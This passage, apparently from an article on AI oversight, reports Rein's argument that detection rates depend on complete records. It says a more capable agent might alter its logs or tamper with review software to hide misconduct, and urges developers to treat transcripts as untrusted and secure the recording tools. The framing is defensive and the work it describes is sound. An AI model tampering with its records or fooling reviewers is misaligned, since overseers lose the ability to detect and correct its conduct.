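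All of these figures depend on complete records. Rein notes that current models seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct from reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. A more capable agent might alter the logs, or write something that changes how the review software displays them. Rein therefore wants developers to treat transcripts as untrusted input and to protect the tools that record and display them as carefully as any other security system. Without these precautions, a company could report a high detection rate that covers only agents that did not tamper with their records.
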